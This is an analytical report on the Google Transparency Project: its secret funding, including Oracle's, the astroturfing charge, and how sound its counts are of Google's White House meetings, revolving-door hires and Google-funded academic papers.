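# The Google Transparency Project and its change into the Tech Transparency Project

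## Who started the Google Transparency Project, and who paid for it?

Campaign for Accountability (CfA), a nonprofit watchdog group in Washington, launched the Google Transparency Project (GTP) on 26 April 2016. The project collected records of Google's dealings with government, especially the US government, and published them in searchable form. On 4 March 2020 CfA extended the work to all the major technology platforms and renamed it the Tech Transparency Project. Watchdog groups monitor powerful people and institutions and publicize conduct they think improper. They can't compel anyone to act, so they rely heavily on public trust, but CfA refused to say who was paying for the project when it launched.

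### Campaign for Accountability

Louis Mayberg and Anne Weismann founded CfA in May 2015. Both came from an older watchdog, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), which Mayberg had founded and chaired and where Weismann had been chief counsel. Parti and Yurus (2015) noted in *Too soon to call TPA a K Street fail?* that CfA was founded after David Brock, a close ally of Hillary Clinton, became chairman of CREW's board, but they did not report whether his arrival led to its founding. Weismann became CfA's executive director. Daniel Stevens, a former CREW researcher, was deputy director when GTP began and took over as executive director in 2017.

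CfA calls itself nonpartisan. InfluenceWatch, a conservative directory of advocacy groups, calls it left-wing, citing two Democratic consultants on CfA's board and its mostly Republican targets. The label may be fair, but it doesn't explain GTP very well, since the project's first releases were about Google's closeness to the Obama White House and one of those two consultants had worked on Obama's 2012 campaign.

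For its first two years, CfA was a project of the Hopewell Fund, a Washington nonprofit that acts as a "fiscal sponsor", taking in donations for younger groups and handling their administration. According to InfluenceWatch, until CfA obtained its own charitable status in May 2017, all its money passed through Hopewell and it filed no tax returns of its own. That period included GTP's entire first year.

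### The launch in April 2016

In its launch release, Campaign for Accountability (2016) said it had spent "much of the past year" on thousands of pages of public records and online documents. Some of these, such as the White House visitor logs, were already public. Agencies release other documents only when someone files a public-records request, a legal demand that, for federal agencies, is made under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). CfA also opened a collection of such documents, beginning with more than 1,500 pages of emails between Google employees and the White House science office, which an independent researcher had passed on. According to the Benton Institute's *Emails show Google's close relationship with the White House*, nothing in the emails suggests improper behavior.

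The first results appeared on 22 April 2016, when the news site The Intercept (2016) published two interactive charts that drew on CfA's data. One showed White House meetings that people from Google had attended. The other showed revolving-door moves, in which people change jobs, in either direction, between government and a company with business before it. The Intercept reported no evidence of a quid pro quo. It was concerned that the White House had come to rely on Google for technical help, most visibly when HealthCare.gov broke down in 2013, and that officials who are grateful to a company may regulate it badly. Google's spokesperson answered with a year-old blog post that listed topics of its White House meetings, from patent reform to smart contact lenses.

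The same day, Campaign for Accountability (CfA) announced the website in *CfA to Launch Project Documenting Google’s Influence on Government* (2016) and asked the public to send in information for it. The site opened four days later with both datasets, which by CfA's count held 427 meetings and 251 moves. Visitors could search or download the data, and CfA said it hoped for a "crowd-sourced investigation" of Google's influence.

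The project chose Google because, according to the launch release, it was the "most prominent, yet under-explored case" of a rich corporation with profitable ties to officials. Weismann also accused Google of inconsistency, saying it had long argued for openness in government, in business and even in its users' private lives but had not been open about its own dealings with the government. She added that the public knew little about Google, even though the company knew a great deal about them.

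The stated reasons are good reasons to study Google, but weaker ones for studying only Google. Vijayan (2016), in *Consumer Watchdog Project to Track Google’s Dealings With U.S*, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had spent more than $16 million on Washington lobbyists in 2015, by far the most of any technology company. But Alphabet ranked only twelfth among all spenders. CfA had never run a campaign of this type before, and its next one, on the asset manager BlackRock, came in June 2018.

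### The search for the funders

On 27 April 2016, the day after the launch, Roberts (2016) reported in the business magazine Fortune that CfA would not say who was paying for the project. In the article, *Who's Behind This Shadow Group Attacking Google?*, Roberts considered the likely funders. Microsoft had financed campaigns against Google before, but a spokesperson said it was not a donor to this one. Oracle, a business software company that was fighting Google in court, did not respond. Roberts also suggested the big news publishers, but offered no evidence.

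In July SiliconBeat, a technology blog of the San Jose Mercury News, made a token donation to CfA and looked at the tax receipt. The receipt came from the New Venture Fund, a charity with heavy support from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, and SiliconBeat reported that CfA was a New Venture Fund project. The Chronicle of Philanthropy summarized the story and suggested that money for the campaign may have come from the two foundations.

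It took this back within a day or so. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Correction* (2016), dated 21 July, Stevens said CfA belonged to the Hopewell Fund. He blamed the receipt on a mistake by Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that did administrative work for both funds and for CfA. Lee Bodner, president of the New Venture Fund and a director of Hopewell, said that his fund had created Hopewell the year before and shared staff with it, but that Hopewell had its own projects and different donors. Both men said neither foundation had given to Hopewell.

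But in a later newspaper report, Government Technology's *Is Google Too Close to Government?*, the New Venture Fund's president conceded that his fund did run CfA and was spinning it off into Hopewell. If so, the receipt was less of a clerical accident than Stevens made it sound, and the assurance that Gates and Hewlett had never given to Hopewell doesn't cover the time before the spin-off.

Still, the claim that foundation money went to GTP is best treated as unsupported. Hewlett said that none of its donations went to the project. A Gates spokeswoman did not answer when asked whether the foundation knew about the New Venture Fund's work on it. A grant to a fund that houses many projects may not reach a particular one, and nobody identified a grant that reached GTP.

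The same report described a possible link between Hopewell and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, which makes it harder to see Hopewell simply as a front for Google's enemies. One of Hopewell's three directors appeared to be Michael Slaby, a technology organizer for both Obama campaigns. Schmidt was reportedly the main investor in Slaby's firm, The Groundwork, one of the firms that CfA's researchers counted together with Google in the revolving-door data. The reporters thought the connection might well be a coincidence.

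The only firm answer came in August, when Roberts followed up on a tip by asking Oracle again. This time Ken Glueck, a senior vice president, replied that Oracle was "absolutely a contributor (one of many)" to the project. *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (Roberts, 2016) also reports that Microsoft repeated its denial and that Stevens declined to name the other donors or explain why CfA kept them secret. AT&T and Yelp, which had their own disputes with Google, also denied involvement.

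Oracle had a clear interest in supporting GTP because it was trying to revive a failed $9 billion lawsuit accusing Google of stealing Oracle code for Android, Google's mobile operating system. Oracle also backed other critics of its rivals. The South China Morning Post carried a report that Oracle had given between $25,000 and $99,999 in one year to the Internet Accountability Project, another group that at first refused to name its funders. That figure does not show how much GTP received.

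### What the tax returns show

CfA's own returns begin with 2017. Siviq's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a web page built from Internal Revenue Service data, gives these totals:

| Year | CfA's income | CfA's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No separate return (money held by Hopewell) | No separate return |
| 2017 | $997,595 | $433,726 |
| 2018 | $1,271,673 | $718,027 |
| 2019 | $1,245,810 | $1,270,630 |

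These sums cover all of CfA's work, which also included ethics complaints against members of Congress and campaigns on reproductive rights and consumer protection. CfA reported all its program spending on a single line in both 2017 and 2018, so the amount spent on GTP in those years can't be determined. The public data don't name donors, and Oracle's share of the funding isn't known for any of these years.

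The returns do allow an estimate of how many large donors CfA had. To show that it has broad support, a US charity adds up the amount each donor gave above 2 percent of the charity's total support, excluding governments and other publicly supported charities. In 2017 CfA's total support was $994,811, so the threshold was about $19,900 per donor. CfA reported $910,311 above that threshold, which leaves $84,500. This remainder includes the first $19,900 from each large donor, so CfA had at most four such donors.

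The 2018 return, which combines 2017 and 2018, gives the same ceiling. The line is about $45,300, with $2,044,705 above it and $220,586 left over. If CfA filled in the form correctly, at most four donors supplied more than nine-tenths of the $2.27 million it raised in those two years. One would have been AFSCME, a union of government workers, which reported giving $90,000 in 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, and at most three others would have given the remaining $2 million or more. According to Siviq, a single gift of shares in 2018 was worth $589,590.

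Glueck's "one of many" described GTP in 2016, so the later figures don't contradict it. But they make it hard to believe that CfA had a wide base of supporters in the following years, and more important to know who the three were.

CfA paid Fusion GPS, the Washington research firm behind the Steele dossier on Donald Trump and Russia, $138,684 in 2018 and, according to InfluenceWatch, $550,580 in 2019. Stevens would not describe the work, according to the conservative Daily Caller's *Liberal Watchdog Group That Targeted Google And Devin Nunes Paid Fusion GPS* (2019). He denied only that CfA had hired the firm to look into Nunes, a Republican congressman. It is not publicly known whether any of the work was research on Google.

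### The charge of astroturfing

Roberts suspected from the first day that GTP was a case of astroturfing, which means presenting a company-funded campaign as the work of independent citizens. He wrote that people who run such operations have an incentive to misrepresent even true data, and that when the public finds out, it trusts honest watchdogs less.

The charge is partly right. Oracle, which was in conflict with Google, was helping to pay for an attack on it under a name with "transparency" in it, and the public learned of this only because a reporter kept asking. But CfA existed before GTP, its founders had done this kind of work before, and it pursued many targets in which Oracle had no obvious interest. It called itself a watchdog and never claimed to be a popular movement. The answer depends on whether Oracle proposed the project or had a say in what it published, and the 2016 reporting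 contains no evidence either way.

Two people who study business were less shocked than Roberts. Daniel Rubinfeld, a former chief economist at the US Department of Justice, told the reporters who wrote the Government Technology story that he saw nothing "nefarious" in it. Michael Cusumano of MIT thought the purpose was clearly to restrain a competitor by influencing policy. He thought it could work, since officials who know that someone is counting their contacts with Google may hesitate to help the company.

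Glueck defended the material as "100 percent public records and accurate." This is a good reply to doubts about individual entries. A reader can check the visitor logs to see whether a Google lobbyist visited the White House on a given day, regardless of who paid for the spreadsheet. But Roberts had already granted that the data might be true. A funder can influence which company the researchers look into and how they describe what they find, and checking individual entries won't reveal that influence.

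CfA itself objected to hidden money when it came from Google. One of GTP's 2016 reports criticized academics who argued for policies that suited Google without disclosing their ties to the company. A year later, Google made the same criticism of CfA in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*.

CfA's launch release said that White House visitor logs revealed "unrivaled access" for Google. Anyone can count the meetings in the logs, but the dataset CfA released can't show whether that access was unrivaled, because it covered only Google and related companies. When the Wall Street Journal published a similar count in 2015, Google responded that Microsoft's people had visited more often, but it did not explain how it had counted them.

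## How did the project count Google's ties to government, and what do the counts show?

GTP's totals for White House meetings and revolving-door moves depend heavily on what the researchers took "Google" and "government" to include.

### White House meetings

The Secret Service clears every visitor to the White House complex who has no permanent pass, and from September 2009 the Obama administration published the resulting logs each month. GTP's researchers searched the logs for people who worked for Google or for two companies belonging to its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt. These were Civis Analytics, a data company in which he was the only investor, and Tomorrow Ventures, his private investment fund.

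A visitor whose name matches a Google employee's may be a different person, or may have joined Google after the visit. According to GTP's method note, the researchers tried to confirm that each visitor was the right person and worked for the company at the time. They then excluded tours, state dinners and public events such as the Easter Egg Roll. They kept meetings of 15 people or fewer, and kept larger ones only if they looked like policy discussions.

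That left 427 meetings between 20 January 2009 and 31 October 2015. *Google's White House Meetings*, GTP's main report on this dataset, lists 363 involving Google and 64 involving the Schmidt companies. Over those 2,475 days, there was a meeting every 5.8 days on average, or every 6.8 days for Google alone, so CfA's phrase "more than once a week" is true either way. The Schmidt companies add 18 percent to Google's own figure, mostly because of Civis, which had at least 51 meetings. Some of these were probably about HealthCare.gov, which Civis helped to repair.

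The Intercept's yearly figures rise from 32 meetings in 2009 to 97 in 2014, with 85 in the first ten months of 2015. The 2009 figure is probably too low, because the routine releases covered only entries from 15 September 2009 onwards (Miller, 2022, *Supplemental Information for “The President Will See Whom Now?”*). GTP did find some earlier meetings, including one between Schmidt and Obama in the administration's second week.

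Matching names also produces errors. When the Wall Street Journal counted about 230 Google visits in 2015, Google (2015) checked its employment records and replied that 33 of the visits, about one in seven, were by people who did not work there at the time. GTP's check on employment dates should have caught many such cases, but its method note gives no error rate. Matching can also miss people, such as a lobbyist who changes her name when she marries.

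The rule about large events matters most for Johanna Shelton, Google's director of public policy and its most frequent visitor. GTP's profile *Johanna Shelton* counts 128 visits, or 94 without large events. GTP used the higher number in the headline, although it had excluded large events to reach its count of 427.

Neither number shows what she discussed. The logs have a field for describing a visit, but Miller found it blank in 30 percent of the Obama-era entries and mostly vague in the rest. GTP inferred topics from the jobs of the people present and from documents it had obtained. This works fairly well for Shelton's 12 meetings with the official in charge of enforcing intellectual property, but much less well for meetings with a general adviser to the president. Weismann conceded the point to Kampis (2016), in *Visitor logs show Google's unrivaled White House access*, but said that so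 much access "certainly suggests a level of influence."

### Job changes in the United States

The second dataset lists revolving-door moves. GTP's *Google's US Revolving Door* reports 258 moves by 251 people. Of these moves, 197 were towards Google and 61 were away from it. The figure of 251 in CfA's launch release was the number of people, not moves.

To count moves between Google and government, the project's analysts searched LinkedIn and other online sources for profiles that mentioned Google together with a term such as "White House", "Congress" or the name of an agency. They also used news reports, lobbying disclosures and a list of revolving-door cases kept by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics. They verified the dates of each job where they could. They called a move direct if the profile showed no job in between and no long gap, and indirect if the person had worked somewhere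 else first. The headline total combines the two, so an official who spent years elsewhere before joining Google counts the same as one who went straight there.

GTP left out interns but otherwise cast its net widely:

- **Campaign staff.** People who worked on national political campaigns count as coming from government.
- **Advisory boards.** Schmidt and the Google director John Doerr appear because Obama appointed them to advisory councils, though both kept their roles at Google.
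- **Outside firms.** The data also cover law firms and lobbyists that had represented Google. Joshua Wright, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, is listed because he joined one of those law firms.

There is a case for including the law firms, since a firm that works for Google can also reward a helpful official, but including them makes the total easy to misread. The headline of The Next Web's *Report shows Google has given 197 former US government employees jobs* (2016) is wrong, because some of the 197 had worked for campaigns and some had joined other firms. The Intercept counted 32 people from Obama's campaign organization and 19 researchers and scientists from NASA. Together these two groups made up about a quarter of the moves towards Google, and neither had regulated the company.

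The Intercept's own totals were slightly different, with 197 moves to Google and 55 from Google to government, so all six missing moves are from Google to government. One may be Schmidt's appointment to a Pentagon board in March 2016, which fell outside The Intercept's period. A difference between the two descriptions of the method might explain some of the others. The Intercept included people who went from Obama's campaign to Google in 2008, whereas GTP mentioned Google employees who had worked on the campaign.

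The moves that bear most directly on regulation are few, but they show more about whether Google was hiring its regulators than the total of 258 does. GTP found nine moves between Google or its outside firms and the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. It also argued that Google had hired from the FTC, apparently in response to the antitrust investigation the agency opened in 2011. Robert Mahini fits this account, since he left the FTC's legal office in late 2012, at the height of the investigation, to become Google's senior policy counsel. Matthew Bye fits it less well, because he left the FTC in 2010, before the investigation began, and worked at Google's outside law firm before joining Google.

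GTP also looked for people who appeared in both datasets. *Did White House meetings violate ethics rules?* named four former Google employees who became White House officials and held at least 19 meetings with the company within a year of changing jobs. Obama's ethics order barred appointees for two years from any "particular matter involving specific parties" that was directly and substantially related to a former employer. A meeting about a contract with Google would fall under that rule, but a general talk about science education probably would not. The logs don't show which kind of meeting these were, so Campaign for Accountability's *CfA Calls on White House to Enforce Ethics Rules* (2016) said only that the officials "may have" broken the rules.

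### Europe

In June 2016 GTP published a smaller dataset for Europe, *Google's European Revolving Door*. It lists at least 80 moves since 2005, 65 into Google and 15 out of it. Google made 18 of the hires in 2011, more than twice as many as the year before. GTP linked the increase to the European Commission's antitrust investigation, which had just begun.

Tactical Tech, a nonprofit that investigates technology and power, reused the data at a week-long workshop in Amsterdam. Sobliye (2017), in *Investigating Google's revolving door*, reported that the group also noticed the 2011 peak but did not have time to explain it. The group guessed that the peak was connected to the 2010 British general election. It saw few moves in 2014 or 2015, which fits poorly with GTP's description of Google's hiring as part of a renewed drive after settlement talks with the Commission collapsed in 2014.

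The workshop also compared the dataset with the European Union's voluntary register of lobbyists. Seven of Google's nine registered lobbyists were in GTP's data, which means that most of the people Google had registered to lobby the EU had passed through the revolving door. The comparison is less useful as a test of how complete the dataset is, because the other two may never have worked in government.

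GTP concluded that Google had "particularly targeted" public institutions in the United Kingdom, where it hired at least 26 officials, or 40 percent of the European total. The method may have inflated that share. Sobliye noted that LinkedIn is used more in Britain and America than in German-speaking countries, where many people prefer a rival site, Xing. Powerful people were also harder to trace online than junior staff. The workshop gathered more than 5,000 tweets and the skills people listed on LinkedIn to try to learn whether Google hired people for their connections. People joining Google most often listed public policy, politics and strategy, which are ordinary skills for a lobbyist and don't show whom they knew.

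### The archive of government records

Unlike a log entry, which gives names and a date, an email can show what someone asked for. In *Coming Soon* (2016), GTP announced that it had sent public-records requests to dozens of institutions and received emails, contracts, meeting records and exchanges about sponsored research. Its first batch, the 1,500 pages of science-office emails, may have come from The Black Vault (2016), a website that publishes government records. The site had requested the office's emails with Google in 2014 and posted about 1,500 pages in July 2016. By December 2016, GTP's archive held more than 43,000 pages, with material from about thirty federal agencies, according to the Tech Transparency Project's search page.

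According to the Benton Institute's summary, the first emails showed Google employees coordinating their messages with the White House and sometimes working around divisions within the administration. The exchange that attracted the most attention took place on 3 January 2013, just before the FTC announced that it would not sue Google. R. David Edelman, a White House internet adviser, wrote to Shelton that he had heard "big news" was coming and asked for Google's press materials. After the announcement, she sent him links to the company's statement and to a letter on the changes it had promised. The Hill's *New emails highlight ties between White House and Google* reported the White House's reply that its staff knew not to discuss specific enforcement actions and respected the FTC's independence.

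GTP's *White House Kept Close Tabs on FTC Google Probe* treated the exchange as evidence against that assurance. In the email, Edelman, a White House aide, asked the target of an investigation for news of its outcome before the outcome was public, but nothing in the exchange suggests that he had affected the decision. GTP had a stronger point about two meetings Edelman held with Bye, by then Google's competition lawyer, in the last weeks of the investigation. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, one meeting concerned Motorola patents, a subject the settlement later addressed.

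GTP counted at least 18 meetings between Edelman and Google, placing him behind only Obama and chief technology officer Todd Park. Six weeks later, CfA's ethics complaint put the number at 28, which would have placed him ahead of both. The complaint's press release did not explain the change.

Other releases were more cautious. In September 2016 CfA reported that Google's self-driving car project had benefited from the company's contacts at the science office and the Department of Transportation. eWeek's *Report Questions Google’s Influence on Driverless Car Regulations* (2016) noted that CfA did not allege anything improper.

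### Was Google's access unusual?

GTP never applied its method to another company, so nobody can tell whether 363 meetings is a lot for a company of Google's size and range of business.

GTP did make a narrower comparison in *Google's Access in Perspective*, which counted visits by the top policy official at each of the 50 biggest spenders on lobbying. Shelton came first with 128, ahead of Alissa Fox of the health insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield, who had 75. These figures include tours and state dinners, as GTP acknowledged in a footnote to Shelton's profile. A larger weakness is that one person's visits don't represent a whole company's. Shelton's 94 smaller meetings were about a quarter of Google's 363, and a company that divided its visits among several lobbyists would look far less active than it was.

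The available figures for Google, Microsoft and Comcast, the cable company, show how much depends on the method:

| Who counted, and what | Google | Microsoft | Comcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 2015: meetings with senior officials | about 230 | not given | about 20 |
| Google, 2015: visits in the same period | about 190 after its corrections | about 270 | about 150 |
| GTP, 2016: visits by the top lobbyist only | 128 | at most 51 | at most 51 |

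Google's figure for Comcast is more than seven times the Journal's, though both came from the same logs. Google didn't explain how it counted, and its figure may be too high because it had a strong incentive to find high numbers for its rivals. But its claim about Microsoft doesn't contradict GTP's, because Microsoft could have sent many different people.

The closest to a fair comparison is between executives. *All the president's friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) uses the visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 to study meetings between corporate executives and federal officials across many companies. According to International Business Times, the most frequent visitors in the study's 2,286 meetings were David Cote of Honeywell with 30, Jeff Immelt of General Electric with 22 and the investment banker Roger Altman with 21. GTP's profile *Eric Schmidt* calls Schmidt's access "unrivaled" based on at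 least 18 meetings. The two studies may not have counted meetings the same way, but these numbers make the claim doubtful. Google's access through Shelton and its other staff may still have been exceptional.

The job changes also lack a reliable comparison. The Conversation set Google's 251 "moves" against 31 for Apple but did not explain where Apple's figure came from. *Leave the Door Open?* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, 2026) used company filings to examine 6,430 directors and executives across the S&P 500, with the same method for every firm. The researchers found that the revolving door varied by agency, seniority and industry, and argued that agencies should collect data on where former employees go. Their method would miss the engineers and junior staff who make up much of GTP's list.

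### From access to influence

Even if Google did have more access than anyone else, that would not show that it got what it wanted. Brown and Huang offer some support for the idea that access helps companies in general. They found that companies' share prices tended to rise after their executives met important officials, and they found some evidence that the companies then received more government contracts and gentler regulation. Those are averages across many firms, though, and a company may get a meeting because it is already likely to win a contract.

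Frequent meetings can also mean that the White House wanted something from the company. Miller's main article, *The President Will See Whom Now?* (2022), found that presidents largely control which interest groups they meet and use the meetings to enlist those groups' resources for presidential goals. Google had many resources to offer. By GTP's count, 18 of its former employees had joined the US Digital Service, a White House unit that fixes government technology, or its sister team 18F.

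GTP drew its most serious inference from the timing of meetings around the FTC investigation. FTC staff had recommended suing on three of the four matters they examined, but in January 2013 the commissioners unanimously closed the case without suing. Fortune (2015), citing the Journal, reported that Google's White House meetings had increased in late 2012. On 30 November, Schmidt met alone with Pete Rouse, a senior adviser to Obama, while Google was negotiating with the FTC. GTP admitted that this pattern "isn't dispositive."

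The timing of the meetings is weaker evidence than it looks. When a company has a meeting every six days, one will fall shortly before almost any government decision. Schmidt's visits were rarer, so his meeting with Rouse deserves more attention. But if his 18 meetings had been scattered at random over the whole period, the chance of at least one falling in the five weeks before the FTC's announcement would still have been about one in five. The FTC also said that its decision on the search complaints followed its staff's advice, which can be true even though the staff wanted to sue on other matters.

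An email from 2015 is better evidence of influence than any of the counts because there is both a request and a result, which the visitor logs could not show. After the Journal revealed the staff's recommendation, Shelton asked the FTC for a public statement to counter the story, and the agency issued one several days later, according to The Hill. Google quoted the statement in its blog post as the FTC's own rebuttal, without mentioning that its lobbyist had asked for it. The FTC was defending its own reputation, however, and might have issued a statement anyway.

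The Intercept's main argument was that the White House's reliance on Google might lead officials to see the world as the company did. This could happen without a secret deal, a record number of visits, or anyone deciding to favor Google. GTP's data fit this concern better than a charge that Google bought influence, because they document both the meetings and the former Google engineers in government. On the separate question of whether this reliance made regulators more lenient, The Intercept pointed to Europe, where officials had brought antitrust charges against Google while the FTC had not. But Europe has different competition laws, and Obama suggested that its regulators were partly protecting European companies.

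## Was its list of Google-funded research accurate?

On 11 July 2017 the Google Transparency Project (GTP) published a report, *Google Academics Inc*, with a list of 329 research papers on public policy, dating from 2005 to 2017, that it described as "in some way funded" by Google. That description is fairly accurate for papers by authors who had taken money from Google themselves, though Google hadn't necessarily paid for each paper. It is much less accurate for the other papers, which made up nearly half the list.

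### How GTP found the papers

GTP had tried a smaller version of the idea in July 2016 with *Google's Silicon Tower*, a report on speakers at policy conferences. Its main example was PrivacyCon, an FTC event for privacy researchers and regulators. The Tech Transparency Project's web version, *Google-Funded Speakers Dominate Policy Conferences*, tied 23 of 41 speakers and 13 of 19 papers to Google, and found that only two of the papers disclosed it. It already counted people who had received grants together with people whose present or past employer had received Google's money.

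Some of those speakers objected in The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016). Nick Feamster of Princeton, who had received more than $1.5 million in research support from Google, pointed out that his talk had described security flaws in a Google thermostat. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon argued that a paper should acknowledge only the money that paid for that paper, and that naming other funders would be "nearly fraudulent." GTP thought readers should also know about an author's other funding, and much of the later dispute was about this question.

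For the 2017 list, the researchers started with conference programs and the CVs of authors with known ties to Google. They then ran three searches on Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic work:

1. They searched for people named on Google's own award pages, together with policy terms such as "antitrust" and "net neutrality", and kept papers published after the year of the author's first award.
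2. They searched for the same terms together with phrases such as "grant from Google", to find papers that acknowledged the company's support.
3. They took the authors from the second search and from their earlier digging, and looked for other policy papers those people had published after Google first supported them.

An analyst checked each result for the right author, a relevant topic and an acknowledgment of Google in the paper itself. A grant listed only on the author's CV did not count as disclosure.

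GTP called funding direct if Google had funded an author, and indirect if an author worked for or was affiliated with an organization that Google funded. Neither label required Google to have paid for the paper itself, so GTP could list everything an author wrote on policy from 2011 to 2017 because of a single grant in 2010.

| | Direct funding | Indirect funding | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding acknowledged | 94 | 19 | 113 |
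| Funding not acknowledged | 85 | 131 | 216 |
| Total | 179 | 150 | 329 |
| Share not acknowledged | 47% | 87% | 66% |

GTP's own table has 29 where this one has 19, but only 19 fits the totals. GTP also wrote that authors with direct funding failed to disclose it in 26 percent of cases. The 85 papers that didn't disclose direct funding are 26 percent of all 329 papers but 47 percent of the 179 directly funded ones, so GTP's error understated how often Google's grantees failed to disclose their funding.

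The percentages also depend on how much effort went into each search. The second search could find only papers that acknowledged Google, while the third was for papers by the same people that might not acknowledge it. More effort on either search would have raised or lowered the 66 percent, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how often Google-funded scholars don't disclose the funding.

### The objections

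Google replied the same day, calling the report "highly misleading" because it attributed to Google any work supported by an organization that the company belonged to or had ever given money to, such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Google also pointed to Oracle's funding of CfA. Oracle said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this report" (Vanian, 2017, *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers*).

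Google was right that GTP counted such ties, but "any work" is an exaggeration. The Net Institute, a research group that Google helped to fund, paid for more than 100 papers between 2013 and 2015 alone, many of them on policy. GTP's whole list has only 150 indirectly funded papers over more than a decade, so it must have left out many.

In *Academics on Google's payroll?*, law professors Bridy and Perzanowski (2017) made the more damaging case. They granted that GTP had found "some troubling examples" of undisclosed funding, but called its method sloppy. They complained that GTP included people who had never received Google's money, and that once it had labeled a scholar "Google-funded," it applied the label to all of that person's later work, even at a new institution.

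Annemarie Bridy and Aaron Perzanowski both had personal reasons to object. GTP had listed two of Bridy's papers because she was an affiliate scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which Google supports, but the position was unpaid. It had listed Perzanowski because he had written papers with Jason Schultz, a former Berkeley professor whose employers had received money from Google, though Perzanowski himself had received none.

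### Settlement money as funding

Part of the case against Schultz was $200,000 that went to a Berkeley law clinic where he had worked. It was a *cy pres* award, which is settlement money given to third parties, usually because dividing it among everyone affected would be impractical. Gmail users had sued Google over Buzz, a social network it had added to their email accounts. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million, largely to groups working on internet privacy. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Court Issues Final Order and Approves Awards in Google Buzz Settlement* lists the clinic's $200,000 among the awards the court approved.

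GTP overstated Google's control over this money when it claimed in *Google's Silicon Tower* that Google could choose the recipients. According to JURIST's *Federal judge approves Google Buzz privacy settlement* (2011), the users' lawyers submitted the list of recipients, other groups could apply, and the judge added one recipient himself, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC's complaint had led the FTC to act against Buzz.

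GTP's suspicion had some basis, though. Before the judge approved the settlement, EPIC (2011) and other privacy groups objected that Google was already funding several of the proposed recipients, and said Google had proposed them itself. So Google may well have influenced the list. But it had to pay the $8.5 million whoever received it, and a judge had the final say, so the award is poor evidence that Google was buying the clinic's support. To connect Perzanowski to Google, GTP had to link the settlement to the clinic, the clinic to Schultz, and Schultz to his co-author's paper.

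Perzanowski also said that he and Schultz had written one of the papers in 2011, before the award that GTP dated to 2012. GTP replied that the court had approved the money in May 2011 and that Google had given at least $25,000 to Schultz's employer in 2010.

### What GTP changed and what it kept

GTP answered its critics on 14 July, three days after the report, in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It removed Bridy's two papers, because she was unpaid, and one that Nicolo Zingales had published before his Google fellowship began. It also admitted that Dan Pemstein had disclosed his funding after all, as had Zingales in another paper. It stopped listing James Losey as a funded author of a 2011 paper, since his fellowship came in 2014.

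It kept most of the entries that people had complained about:

- **Co-authors.** Perzanowski's papers stayed, as did three that Daniel Solove had written with Paul Schwartz, who won a Google research award in 2011. GTP said the database named only Schultz and Schwartz as funded. Without this rule, it argued, most papers by Google-funded authors would drop out, because most had at least one unfunded co-author.
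- **Former fellows.** Google pays students a stipend to work at policy groups. GTP conceded that it had debated whether a small stipend should count years later, but kept these papers because it thought Google used the fellowships to shape future scholars' thinking.
- **Staff of funded institutions.** Barbara van Schewick's work at the Stanford center stayed, although Stanford said her salary and research support came from the law school's general budget. GTP replied that "money is fungible", meaning that a gift to one part of a university frees up money for another.

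The co-author rule is defensible if people read the entries closely, but a headline figure of 329 "Google-funded" papers gives them little reason to. The argument about fungible money is weaker, because by that reasoning nearly everyone at a large university is Google-funded. It is especially weak in van Schewick's case, because although GTP pointed to at least seven of her papers favoring net neutrality, which Google supported, The Intercept had quoted the center's policy of refusing corporate money for its work on that subject.

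GTP had a stronger argument when it said that leaving out institutions would give companies an easy loophole. At George Mason University, James Cooper ran a program within a law center that had received at least $750,000 from Google. Emails first published by Salon indicate that Google offered newspapers an op-ed he had written, and that he asked the company to help plan a symposium. Counting only grants to individuals would miss a relationship like this. GTP had documents for Cooper, but for many of the other indirect entries it offered only an affiliation.

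GTP also added work that people said was missing. The current web version, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc*, gives a total of 330 papers, 65 percent of them without disclosure of the funding. The corrections barely changed the totals because GTP kept the same definitions.

### What the Wall Street Journal found

The Wall Street Journal published *Paying Professors* (Mullins and Nicas, 2017) on the same day as GTP's report. The investigation used thousands of pages of emails that the newspaper had obtained through public-records requests covering more than a dozen professors. Mullins and Nicas reported that Google had paid between $5,000 and $400,000 for research that helped the company defend itself against regulation.

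Fox Business' *Paying Professors*, the fuller newswire copy, reports that Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pitched Google an idea for a paper on copyright and received $18,830. His 2012 paper did not mention Google. When the reporters asked him about this, he said "That's really bad" and called it an oversight. Ryan Calo, then at Stanford, had received one of the $400,000 awards and disclosed it in only one of two later papers on privacy. He said the money had gone to Stanford, but agreed that he should have disclosed it in both.

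In a 2016 paper defending Google's use of data, Daniel Sokol of the University of Florida joked that he and his co-author would be drinking Mai Tais in Hawaii if anyone had sponsored the paper. Both worked for a law firm that represented Google. Sokol had also charged Google $5,000 each for organizing two online symposiums on patents. Those fees make the joke misleading, even though they were not payment for the paper.

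Two former insiders told the reporters that in some years Google's Washington staff had drawn up wish lists of papers, with titles, abstracts and budgets, and then looked for authors. Deven Desai, whom Google hired in 2010 to find such authors, said he spent more than $2 million in two years on papers and conferences. These accounts are stronger evidence of a deliberate program than GTP's list, which could only match authors to funding.

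The list is weaker evidence that the money changed anyone's conclusions. Heald and Desai both said the payments came without conditions. Google helped fund two papers by Jorge Contreras of the University of Utah, who said the company picked professors who already agreed with it rather than paying them to change their positions. Daniel Crane of the University of Michigan turned down Google's offers and still argued against regulating search engines. If Contreras is right, the money mostly affected which views got written up and heard. That could still mislead a regulator who took the papers for a fair sample of expert opinion.

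The newspaper disclosed its own conflict of interest. Its owner, News Corp, had complained to European regulators about Google's treatment of news articles. But the emails and the professors' admissions are evidence whatever News Corp's motives were. They also cast doubt on Google's claim that it "requires" grantees to disclose its funding, since some of its award letters said only that it would "appreciate" an acknowledgment.

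### What is left without the indirect funding

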